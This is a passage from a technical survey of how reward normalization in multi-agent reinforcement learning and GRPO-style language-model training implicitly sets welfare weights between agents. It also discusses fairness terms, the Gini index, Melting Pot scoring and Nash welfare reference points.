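PopArt can have either effect. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) trains one policy to play all 57 Atari games. It keeps a separate μ and σ for each game and uses them to normalize both the policy's updates and the value targets, which gives each game the weight 1/σ. With the original rewards, this raised the median score across games from 0.3 percent of human performance to 107 percent. A version with separate value outputs for each game but no normalization did slightly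 worse than the original system, so the rescaling caused the improvement.

Hessel and colleagues wanted every game to have a similar influence on learning. This is fairly harmless for games, because a better score in one doesn't require a worse score in another, except where the two compete for the network's capacity. Agents that share an environment often face a direct trade-off, as A and B do between x and y, and the weights then determine which agent gives up return for the other.

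### Deviations that change during training

The standard deviations in training code usually come from recent episodes, so they depend on the current policy and include luck. An agent can therefore lose influence merely because its environment is noisy. Suppose random traffic raises or lowers B's return by 10 with equal probability under each of x, y and z. B's expected returns stay the same, but σ_B rises from about 2.1 to 10.2, the exchange rate k falls from 1.79 to 0.36, and the choice changes from y to x.

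Learning also changes the deviations. Hessel and colleagues found that the deviations in some games changed by orders of magnitude during training. The table shows the effect in the running example when a controller plays w = (0, −20) with some probability and otherwise chooses x, y or z with equal probability.

| Probability of w | k = σ_A/σ_B | Joint policy with the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
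| 25% | 0.37 | x |
| 5% | 0.66 | x |
| 1% | 1.16 | x |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | y |

An untrained controller fails often, so its early updates favour x over y. Once failures are rare, the updates favour y if the controller still tries z often enough. The joint policy it finally learns may therefore depend on how quickly it stops exploring.

In general, no fixed welfare function describes these updates. A welfare function takes only the expected returns as inputs, but two policies can have the same expected returns and different deviations. A controller that plays x and z with equal probability has expected returns of (5.5, 4.5) and k = 1.8. A controller that plays x 30.4 percent of the time, y 35.4 percent, z 33.1 percent and w 1 percent has the same expected returns, but its k is about 1.15. The update therefore favours y over x for the first controller and x over y for the second. A welfare function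 would have to weigh a small gain for B against a small loss for A in the same way for both.

The simplest remedy is to measure the deviations once. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which trains a medical language model on several kinds of reward, fixes each reward's mean and deviation in advance because both fluctuate sharply early in training. The weights then stay constant, so every update optimizes the same weighted sum of rewards. The weights still depend on the data used to measure the deviations, although the paper describes the result as free of scale bias.

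Tracking recent returns has risks even when only one agent is learning. The score counter in the Atari game Asterix resets to zero at a million points, so the agent receives a reward of minus one million. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, PopArt's running statistics jumped after such events and performance repeatedly collapsed. Their method, which uses all data since the start of training, remained stable.

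### Group normalization and teams of language models

Training for language models has shifted the normalization from value targets to advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, needs no value network. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

(Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. If three of four attempts succeed, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each success gets an advantage of 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to everything the model wrote in it.

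*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to teams of language models with different roles, such as searching for information and writing the answer. The whole team receives a single reward for success, but agents may act in different attempts and a different number of times. Suppose four of five attempts succeed, and the search agent acts once in one successful attempt and three times in the failed one. The group's mean reward is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent's advantage is 0.5 for one action and −2 for each of the other three. The average of their squares is about 3, and values this large can cause sudden, damaging updates.

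Dr. MAS instead uses the mean and deviation over the steps in which the agent itself acted. The search agent's mean is then 0.25 and its deviation 0.43. Its advantages become 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, and their average square is exactly 1. In general, Feng and colleagues show that group-wide statistics multiply the main part of agent k's average squared gradient by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

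whereas an agent's own statistics reduce this factor to 1.

They tested a team of two agents on mathematics and a team of three on questions that require searching. For each team they tried two model sizes, with all roles sharing one model or each role having its own. Average accuracy in mathematics was 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. In three of the four search settings it was about 1 to 2.4 points higher. In the fourth, with separate copies of the larger model, it rose from 28.0 to 43.8 percent, which accounts for most of the average gain on search. The gain there was so large because the team trained with ordinary GRPO had learned to stop calling the search agent.

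For that setting, they also tested each part of the normalization separately. Using each agent's own mean with the group's deviation gave 39.1 percent, and using each agent's own deviation with the group's mean gave 42.9 percent. Using each agent's own deviation, the part that could act as a welfare weight, therefore contributed more to the improvement.

Dr. MAS is meant to make training stable, not fair. Since all the agents have the same reward, no agent's gain is another's loss. When they share one model, the standard deviations can affect which role the model adapts to most, but not whose reward counts. If the same code were applied to agents with different rewards and a shared model, it would set the weights k. Dr. MAS does not claim that these weights would be appropriate, and the idea that equal variance gives agents equal say would need a separate argument.

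### Normalizing before or after the sum

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies one language model trained on several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Researchers usually add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. GDPO first normalizes each reward within the group, then adds the results and rescales the total across the batch. The rewards belong to a single policy, so there are no separate agents whose interests need comparing, but the algebra is the same as for agents with shared parameters.

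Suppose a group consists of three attempts that end in x, y and z, with A's and B's returns as the two rewards. The sums are 12, 11 and 8, so GRPO gives advantages of 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37 and reinforces x most. Normalizing each reward first gives the variance-normalized sums found earlier, −0.12, 0.25 and −0.13, before the rescaling across the batch, so only y is reinforced. The options are now the attempts the model sampled, so the weights also change from one group to the next.

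The paper's main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. With two attempts, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, because the better attempt scores higher on both rewards. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions and extend this argument. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish attempts that have the same total reward but different individual rewards, whereas GDPO can.

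However, treating equal totals alike is a defect only if the designer wants to maximize something other than the total. Someone who values both rewards equally in their original units should be indifferent between (10, 2) and (6, 6). GDPO scores them differently because it maximizes a different sum. The example with totals of 1 and 2 is a better objection, because there GRPO ignores how much better one attempt is than the other.

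Liu and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, calling software tools | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B, AIME mathematics problems | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

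The tool-calling results are averages over five runs. With GDPO, far fewer of the small model's responses to the AIME problems were too long, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, GDPO also made the model more accurate than it was before training, but its advantage over GRPO was smaller. For the 7B model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics benchmarks.

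GDPO also allows a designer to multiply each normalized reward by a chosen weight, but the exchange rate between the original rewards also depends on their standard deviations within the group. If 15 of 16 attempts are short enough and 8 are correct, the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.5, so with equal weights, being short enough counts about twice as much as being correct. This ratio grows as the share of attempts that are short enough approaches 100%, but once all 16 are short enough, the length reward has no effect.

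For the 7B model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses were too long, under either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that length is much easier to improve than correctness, so the model improves it first regardless of the weights. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

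### When the deviation is close to zero

Dividing by a deviation turns small differences into large ones. If A's return doesn't depend on the choice between two joint policies and B's differs by 0.01, normalization makes that 0.01 as important as a difference of 100 would be. If neither return varies, the code divides by zero.

Most implementations therefore set a floor. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest a minimum variance, and Hessel and colleagues keep σ between 0.0001 and one million. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one system to control several types of four-legged robot. It divides each type's rewards by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its returns, or by 1 if the gap is smaller. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme episodes from setting the scale. But the floor of 1 is in units of reward, so if every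 return were a thousand times smaller, the floor would apply to every robot type and the method would no longer equalize anything.

A floor doesn't prevent a more serious failure that Wang (2026) describes in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language models with GRPO on long tasks, including household tasks in a text-based environment where success earned 10 points and failure earned none. The models also received a reward at each step when their predictions of the next observation improved, multiplied by a coefficient λ of 0.1. Over an episode, this reward could add or subtract at most 0.1, which seems too little to matter beside the 10 points for success.

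Early in training, though, all the attempts in a group often fail. If other small penalties don't vary much, the total rewards then differ only by λsᵢ, where sᵢ is attempt i's total change in prediction score. Writing s̄ for the mean of these totals and σₛ for their standard deviation, the advantage is

λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

so λ cancels. Suppose two of four failed attempts have a bonus of 0.1 and the others have none. Their advantages are 1 and −1, and they would be the same with a bonus of 0.01. In a group where half the attempts succeed, σ is about 5, and a bonus of 0.1 hardly matters.

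Wang tested bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and with each one the household agents ended with a success rate of 1 percent or less. They had learned to stay in situations where the next observation was easy to predict. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation restored the success rate to that of agents trained without the bonus. The experiments use one kind of bonus and models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the cancellation follows from the formula.

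This can also happen to a sum across agents, even if the code adds the returns before normalizing them. In any group of episodes where A's return is constant, the advantages depend only on B's return, and the exchange rate k cancels just as λ does. If B's return includes a small training bonus, the shared policy may learn to pursue that bonus in all such groups, however small k is.

But removing the division is not always safe. When Liu and colleagues removed it from GRPO in the tool-calling task, the model never learned the required format and scored zero for correct format.

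### Separating stability from welfare weights

A designer can often get stable training without letting the deviations set k. The value network can use normalized targets for each agent if the code converts its predictions back to the original units, as MAPPO does. The code can then add A's advantages to k times B's, using the designer's choice of k, and divide the total by one number for the whole batch. This division changes only the step size. Using one number instead of one for each group also avoids magnifying groups in which almost nothing varies.

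If the agents' returns differ so much in size that this doesn't work, the designer can fix the deviations in advance and include them in the stated weights. If the deviations have to change during training, the designer can at least record σ_A/σ_B throughout. In the running example, the updates favoured y throughout if this ratio stayed between 4/3 and 5/2, and switched between x and y if it crossed 4/3.

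## Comparing rewards between agents in fairness training and evaluation

Some researchers make each agent's reward depend on what the other agents receive. Most study social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. In the game Harvest, for example, agents earn points by collecting apples, and apples grow back only if the agents leave others nearby uneaten. An agent that loses points for getting ahead of its neighbours may take fewer apples. But this penalty requires comparing rewards between agents, and the comparison may only reflect how the designer set the units.

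### Two fairness terms

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike inequality in 1999. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. Agent i, one of N agents, learns from the modified reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

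Here α is the penalty for being behind another agent and β is the penalty for being ahead. This α is unrelated to the alpha-fair family. Agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less: eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ(t), with λ between 0 and 1.

In Harvest, a single agent with a penalty for being behind was enough to protect the apples, because it learned to fine agents that took too many. But the group lost a lot to the fines. In a simpler game, one agent had half as many apples as the other and could press a button that destroyed the other's remaining apples. Agents with the same penalty pressed it, even though this gained them no apples.

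McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use a ratio instead of a difference. Their method, social value orientation, computes the angle

θᵢ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

where r̄ is the average reward of the other agents. The agent has a target angle θ* and learns from rᵢ − w|θ* − θᵢ|, where w is a weight. A target of 0° stands for selfishness, 45° for equal rewards and 90° for altruism.

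Both methods require comparisons of levels. Inequity aversion depends on which agent is ahead and by how much, so it needs full comparability. The angle needs a shared zero as well, because it depends on a ratio. McKee and colleagues point out that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number leaves the angle unchanged. But doubling the rewards doubles rᵢ without changing the penalty, so it has the same effect on behaviour as halving w.

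In the running example, suppose A has β = 0.6 and applies the formula to whole returns. It gets 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 from x and 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 from y, so it prefers y. If B's designer adds 6 to B's returns, x becomes (10, 8) and is worth 8.8 to A. Policy y becomes (6, 11) and is worth at most 6, because A is now behind B, so A prefers x. Under social value orientation, the policy with the angle closest to 45° also changes from y (40°) to x (39°).

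This is a more serious problem than a change in a welfare ranking, because shifting B's zero point changes A's objective.

### Five extra years in prison

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness over Equality* that comparing raw rewards can encourage selfish behaviour when agents have different opportunities. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. Each prisoner's reward is minus the number of years served, and the last column shows the rewards after range normalization.

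| Outcome | Years (first offender, repeat offender) | Normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the first offender defects | 0, 8 | 1, 0 |
| Only the repeat offender defects | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Applying the fairness formula shows how the raw comparison goes wrong. Without the repeat offender's extra years, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if β is above 1/3, because a lone defector serves one year less but gets three years ahead. With the extra years, the repeat offender is behind in every outcome, and defecting always narrows the gap by three years, so the penalty for being behind gives it another reason to defect. The first offender is always ahead, so with β above 1/3 it cooperates even against a defector. In the only equilibrium, then, the first offender cooperates and serves three years while the repeat offender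 defects and serves five.

If the formula compares normalized rewards, mutual cooperation leaves no gap between the agents. It is an equilibrium if β is above 1. This threshold is higher than before because a lone defector now gets ahead by 1 instead of 3.

In games with many steps, Demir and colleagues normalize the running totals:

êᵢ(t) = (eᵢ(t) − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of eᵢ so far. A new factor φᵢ multiplies each agent's fairness penalties, so the designer can hold more influential agents to a stricter standard. Agents also no longer have constant access to everyone's rewards. They learn how the agents they can see are doing, and those agents pass on older estimates for the rest.

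### Coins and Harvest with unequal rewards

Demir and colleagues test these changes in two games. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. In Harvest, ten agents collect apples and can zap each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. In the unequal versions, low-reward agents get 0.5 per coin or apple and high-reward agents get 1.5. The penalties in Coins change in proportion, to 1 and 3.

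Every reward an agent can receive is thus multiplied by the same number. This changes only the unit of reward, so any new reason to behave differently comes from the fairness terms.

In Coins, agents without a fairness term took coins of both colours, and their average return fell to about zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the high-reward agent. With its modified version, both agents learned to collect only their own coins. Social value orientation helped only a little, but its modified version did better.

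The effects of comparing raw rewards were clearer in Harvest. With inequity aversion, low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the two types zapped about equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward agents, since this narrows the gap in rewards. The modified version removed the difference between the types and made the harvest more sustainable.

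They also gave some agents different abilities while keeping the reward per item equal. In one version of Harvest, for example, half the agents had a wider beam. The modified methods led to more cooperation there too.

### Which of the three changes helped

Each result comes from ten training runs. No experiment tests the three changes separately, but the paper's appendix contains some clues. In Coins, each agent can see the whole grid, so the restriction to local information makes no difference and the improvement must come from normalization, the factors φᵢ or both. In Harvest with unequal beams, the modified methods still did better although the two types had similar reward ranges, so correcting for unequal ranges can't explain the improvement.

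The factors could account for much of the improvement. For inequity aversion in Coins, φ was 4 for the low-reward agent, 12 for the high-reward agent and 13.5 for a standard agent, so the modified agents differed from the original ones in how heavily they weighted fairness as well as in what they compared. Some increase in that weight makes sense, because normalization can shrink the gaps, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. But Demir and colleagues checked the original methods' settings on games with equal rewards, and did not give those methods such factors in the games with unequal rewards.

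A run with normalization alone would show how much normalization contributes. The evidence against comparing raw rewards is stronger, because the formulas predict that low-reward agents will gain from reducing high-reward agents' rewards.

### An agent that has known only poor outcomes

When returns are normalized by experience, the measured inequality of an outcome can depend on whether the worse-off agent has experienced a better one, a weakness that these experiments don't test. Suppose A's returns have varied between 1 and 10, but B's have only varied between 1.8 and 2. Under x, with returns of (10, 2), both agents are at the top of their ranges and have normalized values of 1, so the fairness term gives neither a reason to move to y. If B ever experiences y, its maximum rises to 5 and its normalized value under x falls to about 0.06.

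The running totals in Harvest have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose one agent eats an apple every second step and another eats one every fifth step, both started from zero, and neither has ever done better. With the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, their normalized totals average about 0.95 and 0.80, so a gap of 2.5 to 1 in apples shrinks to about 1.2 to 1.

Normalizing each agent's rewards by its own running maximum is most problematic when some agents keep others away from the apples. In an experiment from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie et al., 2017), only one of twelve agents could temporarily remove others. It learned to guard a territory and collected more apples than the rest. Agents shut out from the start would have low maxima, so normalizing would hide part of their disadvantage. The problem is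 smaller for agents that once had plenty, because a running maximum never falls.

In Demir and colleagues' games with unequal rewards, the ranges settled quickly and clearly reflected the difference in reward per item, but all the agents could reach the same kinds of outcomes. A safer denominator would be the best return an agent could achieve, whether or not it has achieved it. However, this is the range over all joint policies, which takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to extreme outcomes.

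### Difference in units or real disadvantage

When both prisoners cooperate, the repeat offender gets the same normalized reward as the first offender, 0.67, but serves six years while the first offender serves one. The normalization is reasonable for judging whether a prisoner is cooperating, since no choice in the game affects the extra five years, but it is misleading for judging how well off the prisoners are.

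Demir and colleagues motivate their method with progressive taxation, which taxes people who earn more at higher rates. This requires comparing raw incomes, because a tax office that knew only how each person's income compared with their own best and worst years couldn't tell a rich person from a poor one. The factors φᵢ restore the comparison between agents, since the designer decides which agents have an advantage.

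Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, take nearly the opposite view of unequal opportunities from Demir and colleagues. In their Unfair Coins game, 15 out of 16 coins are green and the rest are red, but the rewards and penalties are the same for both agents. If each agent collects only its own colour, the green agent gets 15 points for every 1 the red agent gets. This outcome fits the mutual cooperation that Demir and colleagues aim for, in which each agent does as well as it can within its own range. Kim and Sycara consider it unfair and want the green agent to give up some coins.

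The method computes one gradient for an agent's own return and another for the group's average return. When the two conflict, it follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. This choice compares raw returns, so an agent below the average puts its own return first. The two agents ended up with nearly equal returns.

Equalizing the agents' returns in this game greatly reduces the group's total. When the red agent takes a green coin, it gains 1 and the green agent loses 2. The green agent would have gained 1 by taking the coin itself. Out of 16 coins, the red agent would have to take an average of 3.5 green ones to equalize the returns. Each agent would then get 4.5 points, and the group's total would be 9 instead of 16.

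The two versions of Coins help separate a difference in units from a real disadvantage. In the version with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, the agents have access to equal numbers of coins and differ only in the points they get per coin. A designer could remove this inequality by editing the reward function, without changing anything that happens in the game. In Unfair Coins, both agents get the same points per coin, but the red agent has access to fewer coins, and changing the units would not give it more. The extra prison years are also a real disadvantage in this sense. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, likewise aim to equalize outcomes between agents of different types, and report doing so without losing efficiency.

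This test is less decisive when the points represent something. In Allelopathic Harvest, a game in the Melting Pot test suite, players get 2 points for berries of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster if most plants have the same colour, so the group has to favour one side's taste. If everyone plants red, a player who prefers green gets half as many points per berry as one who prefers red. This is a real disadvantage if the points reflect how much each player values the berries. Dividing each player's points by 2, the reward for a favourite berry, would preserve it. But if a player who prefers green had only ever eaten red berries, normalizing by experience would remove it.

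When one agent's rewards are lower, a designer should ask what that agent is getting less of. If it is something that matters to someone, such as apples or years, normalization may hide a disadvantage. If it is only points, the raw comparison has no clear meaning.

### The Gini index

Researchers also compare raw returns when they measure the fairness of trained agents. Perolat and colleagues introduced a widely used equality measure based on the Gini index, which economists use for incomes:

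E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is agent i's return. The fraction is the Gini index, so E is 1 when all returns are equal and positive. For two agents with returns A and B, E simplifies to 1 − |A − B| / (2(A + B)).

Multiplying all returns by the same positive number doesn't change the Gini index, but adding the same number to all of them does. *Unifying the Hoover and Gini indices* (Vila, Saulo and Quintino, 2026) shows that adding a positive constant c to every return multiplies the index by μ/(μ + c), where μ is the average return before the addition. The table applies the equality measure to the running example.

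| Joint policy | Returns (A, B) | Equality | With 6 added to B | With 20 added to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 2) | 0.67 | **0.94** | 0.92 |
| y | (6, 5) | **0.95** | 0.85 | **0.99** |
| z | (1, 7) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

Adding 6 to B's returns makes x the most equal policy instead of y. Adding the same amount to both agents' returns can also change the ranking, even though it does not change the difference between them. Policy x is more equal than z on the original numbers, but z is more equal once the shared bonus exceeds 2. Two research groups could therefore disagree about which policy is fairer because one gives every agent a bonus for completing the episode.

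Negative returns cause worse problems. For w = (0, −20), E is 1.5, which is higher than its value for perfect equality. If the returns add up to zero, the formula divides by zero. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, explain that once some values are negative, the index no longer measures a share of the maximum possible inequality, even if it falls between 0 and 1. Economists often replace negative values with zero or drop them, but an agent with a return of −50 would then count the same as one with a return of 0, or not at all.

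Perolat and colleagues avoided negative returns because the beam in their game removed agents without costing them points. Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine of 50 points, in a game where an apple is worth 1, and kept the same equality formula. McKee and colleagues used the same fine and reported that returns were negative early in training because agents fined each other so often. Their angle is also ambiguous when rewards are negative. As Demir and colleagues point out, rewards of (10, −2) and (−10, 2) give A the same angle, although A is far ahead in the first case and far behind in the second.

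The problem also appears in published results. With two agents and no negative returns, the Gini index can't exceed 0.5. Jain's index, another fairness measure, divides the square of the summed returns by the number of agents times the sum of the squared returns, and can't fall below 0.5 under the same conditions. For selfish agents in Unfair Coins, Kim and Sycara report a Gini index of 0.509 and a Jain's index of 0.498. At least one return must therefore have been negative, which makes both numbers hard to interpret as degrees of fairness. This hardly affects their conclusion, because their own method's Gini index was far lower, at 0.010.

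*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small positive constant to the average in the denominator. This avoids dividing by zero when every agent has nothing, but it wouldn't make the index meaningful for negative returns. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) describes a better fix: dividing by the average absolute value instead, which gives w an equality of 0.5. The result still depends on where each agent's zero is, so this helps only if zero means the same thing for every agent.

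### Melting Pot scores

Melting Pot tests whether trained agents can deal with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) scores a group of agents by the average of their individual returns, excluding the unfamiliar partners' returns. Inequality is only an optional secondary measure.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) keeps this average but rescales it separately for each test scenario, so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. This allows scores to be averaged across games with very different rewards. But the rescaling comes after the agents' returns have been averaged, so it can't correct a difference in units between agents. If A and B were the agents being tested, the rescaled averages would rank x, y and z as the raw sums do, so doubling B's rewards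 would still put y ahead of x.

Combining agents' returns without normalizing them is harmless in games where every agent gets 1 point per apple and an apple is equally valuable whoever eats it. It needs more justification in Allelopathic Harvest, where the points depend on each agent's taste, and in games with different roles, which Melting Pot 2.0 added. For those games, a table of average returns for each role would let readers choose how to weigh one role's points against another's.

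The rescaling between games has a weakness similar to the effect of w on range normalization. In Coins, agents that act at random get a large negative score, while agents that take every coin get about zero. Agapiou and colleagues warn that all the trained agents therefore look successful after rescaling, although none learned to cooperate.

High scores in other games may not indicate cooperative ability either. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents to Melting Pot. Some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation.

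## Nash welfare and the choice of a zero point

Fairness terms and equality indices give misleading results when agents' returns are on different scales. Nash welfare, the product of the agents' gains over their zero points, avoids this problem without normalizing returns. But it requires choosing a zero point for each agent, and changing that choice can change which joint policy scores highest.

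### Why the units cancel

Let dᵢ be agent i's return at the reference point, so that its gain under a joint policy π is Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ. If a designer multiplies all of agent i's rewards by a positive number aᵢ, both terms grow by that factor, and so does the gain. The product of the gains becomes

a₁a₂…aₙ × (J₁(π) − d₁)(J₂(π) − d₂)…(Jₙ(π) − dₙ)

The factor in front doesn't depend on π, so the ranking stays the same. With the reference point at (0, 0), tripling B's rewards in the running example raises the products from 20, 30 and 7 to 60, 90 and 21, and y still ranks first.

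In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) study one program that serves several users, each with a separate reward. They point out that designers who maximize Nash welfare don't have to tune the relative scales of those rewards.

Shilov and colleagues prove that ratios of products are also independent of the units. The product for y is therefore 1.5 times the product for x in any units. The geometric mean, which for two agents is the square root of the product, gives the same ranking but a ratio of only 1.22. The same improvement in Nash welfare can thus be reported as 50 percent using the product or 22 percent using the geometric mean.

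A designer can still favour one agent by raising its gain to a power. If B's gain is raised to the power c, y ranks first when c is between about 0.56 and 5.3, x ranks first when c is lower, and z ranks first when c is higher. These exponents are welfare weights that a change of unit can't alter. In the irrigation example of Shilov and colleagues, the exponents are the farmers' water rights.

### The rest of the alpha-fair family

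Nash welfare is the case α = 1 of the alpha-fair family. For any other α, multiplying an agent's returns by a gives

(aJ)^(1−α) / (1−α) = a^(1−α) × J^(1−α) / (1−α)

so the change of unit acts as a weight of a^(1−α) on that agent's term. This weight equals 1 for every a only if α = 1. In that case the term is log(aJ) = log a + log J, and log a drops out of every comparison. When α is below 1, an agent gains influence if its designer inflates its rewards. When α is above 1, it loses influence. The table shows which joint policy wins.

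| α | B's returns divided by 20 | Original returns | B's returns multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | x | x | z |
| 1/2 | x | y | z |
| 1 (Nash) | y | y | y |
| 2 | z | y | x |
| Infinity (minimum) | z | y | x |

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use p-means, a family of functions that rank policies in the same order as the alpha-fair family with α = 1 − p. They write that only p-means satisfy a list of axioms that includes "independence of scale". Given the table, this can only mean that multiplying every agent's returns by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

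One approach is to find a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p, rather than choosing one p. All rewards must be positive, and the size of the set depends on κ, the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. κ in turn depends on where zero is placed. If rewards range from 1 to 10, κ is 10. Adding 90 to every reward lowers κ to about 1.1. Every policy then achieves at least 91 percent of the maximum for every p, so any single policy counts as nearly optimal.

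### Axioms for the product

John Nash derived the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. His model consists of the pairs of utilities they can reach by agreement, including by lottery, and the pair they get if the talks fail. Nash required the agreement to be efficient and to give equal gains when the two people's positions are symmetrical. He also required it to stay the same if either person's utility is measured with a different unit or zero, or if options they didn't choose are removed. Only the agreement with the largest product of gains meets all these conditions.

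The invariance holds only for positive affine transformations. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* explains that where it fails, different utility functions for the same preferences can lead to different agreements. For example, taking the square root of B's returns preserves B's ranking but changes the products to 14.1, 13.4 and 2.6, so x replaces y as the choice. Shapley (1967) argues in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that a theory of bargaining can't work with rankings alone, because bargaining tests how badly people want things.

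Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended Nash's idea in 1979 from choosing an agreement to ranking all options. Their reference point was a state among the worst imaginable for everyone. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) adapts Kaneko and Nakamura's proof to a program that must choose one policy for n people with different reward functions.

The central axiom requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each agent's returns under them. For x and y, these ratios are 10/6 for A and 2/5 for B. The axiom rules out dependence on units, but it also requires a meaningful zero, since adding a constant to an agent's returns changes the ratio. Mandal and Gan add strong Pareto, anonymity and a continuity condition. They prove that if every state has at least four available actions, only the Nash product and increasing functions of it satisfy all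 four axioms. The minimum violates the ratio axiom because it depends on units.

*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) shows that when all utilities are positive and each person's utility scale has a fixed zero but its own unit, the only continuous rankings that satisfy strong Pareto order outcomes by the product of people's utilities, each raised to a positive power. These powers can differ between people, but they must be equal if the ranking also satisfies anonymity, meaning that it doesn't depend on who receives which utility.

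### Choosing the reference point

Shifting the zero of an agent's returns can change which option has the largest product. If B's designer adds 6 to B's returns and the reference point stays at (0, 0), the products become 80, 66 and 13, so the choice moves from y to x.

This happens because the product responds to proportional changes. Going from x to y multiplied B's gain by 2.5 before the shift, but multiplies it by only 11/8 afterward, which is too little to offset A's loss of 40 percent. Any shift of more than 2.5 points has the same effect. An agent therefore has more influence if its reference point is high, because its gain is then smaller and each additional point is a larger proportional change.

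As with Hall and colleagues' fixed benchmark, the shift cancels if the reference point is an actual outcome that the designer evaluates with the same reward function. A bonus added at every step cancels only if the reference episode is as long as the others. Even when the shift cancels, the ranking still depends on which outcome the designer picks. The table shows the products for five candidates with hypothetical returns.

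| Reference point | Returns there (A, B) | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of zero | (0, 0) | 20 | **30** | 7 |
| Random policies | (0, −20) | **220** | 150 | 27 |
| Non-participation | (0, −4) | **60** | 54 | 11 |
| Equilibrium play | (5, 1) | **5** | 4 | A loses |
| Guaranteed minimum | (0, 1) | 10 | **24** | 6 |

Zero reward is a natural reference point when rewards count something, such as apples, but an arbitrary one when rewards include penalties and bonuses or when a program learned them from comparisons.

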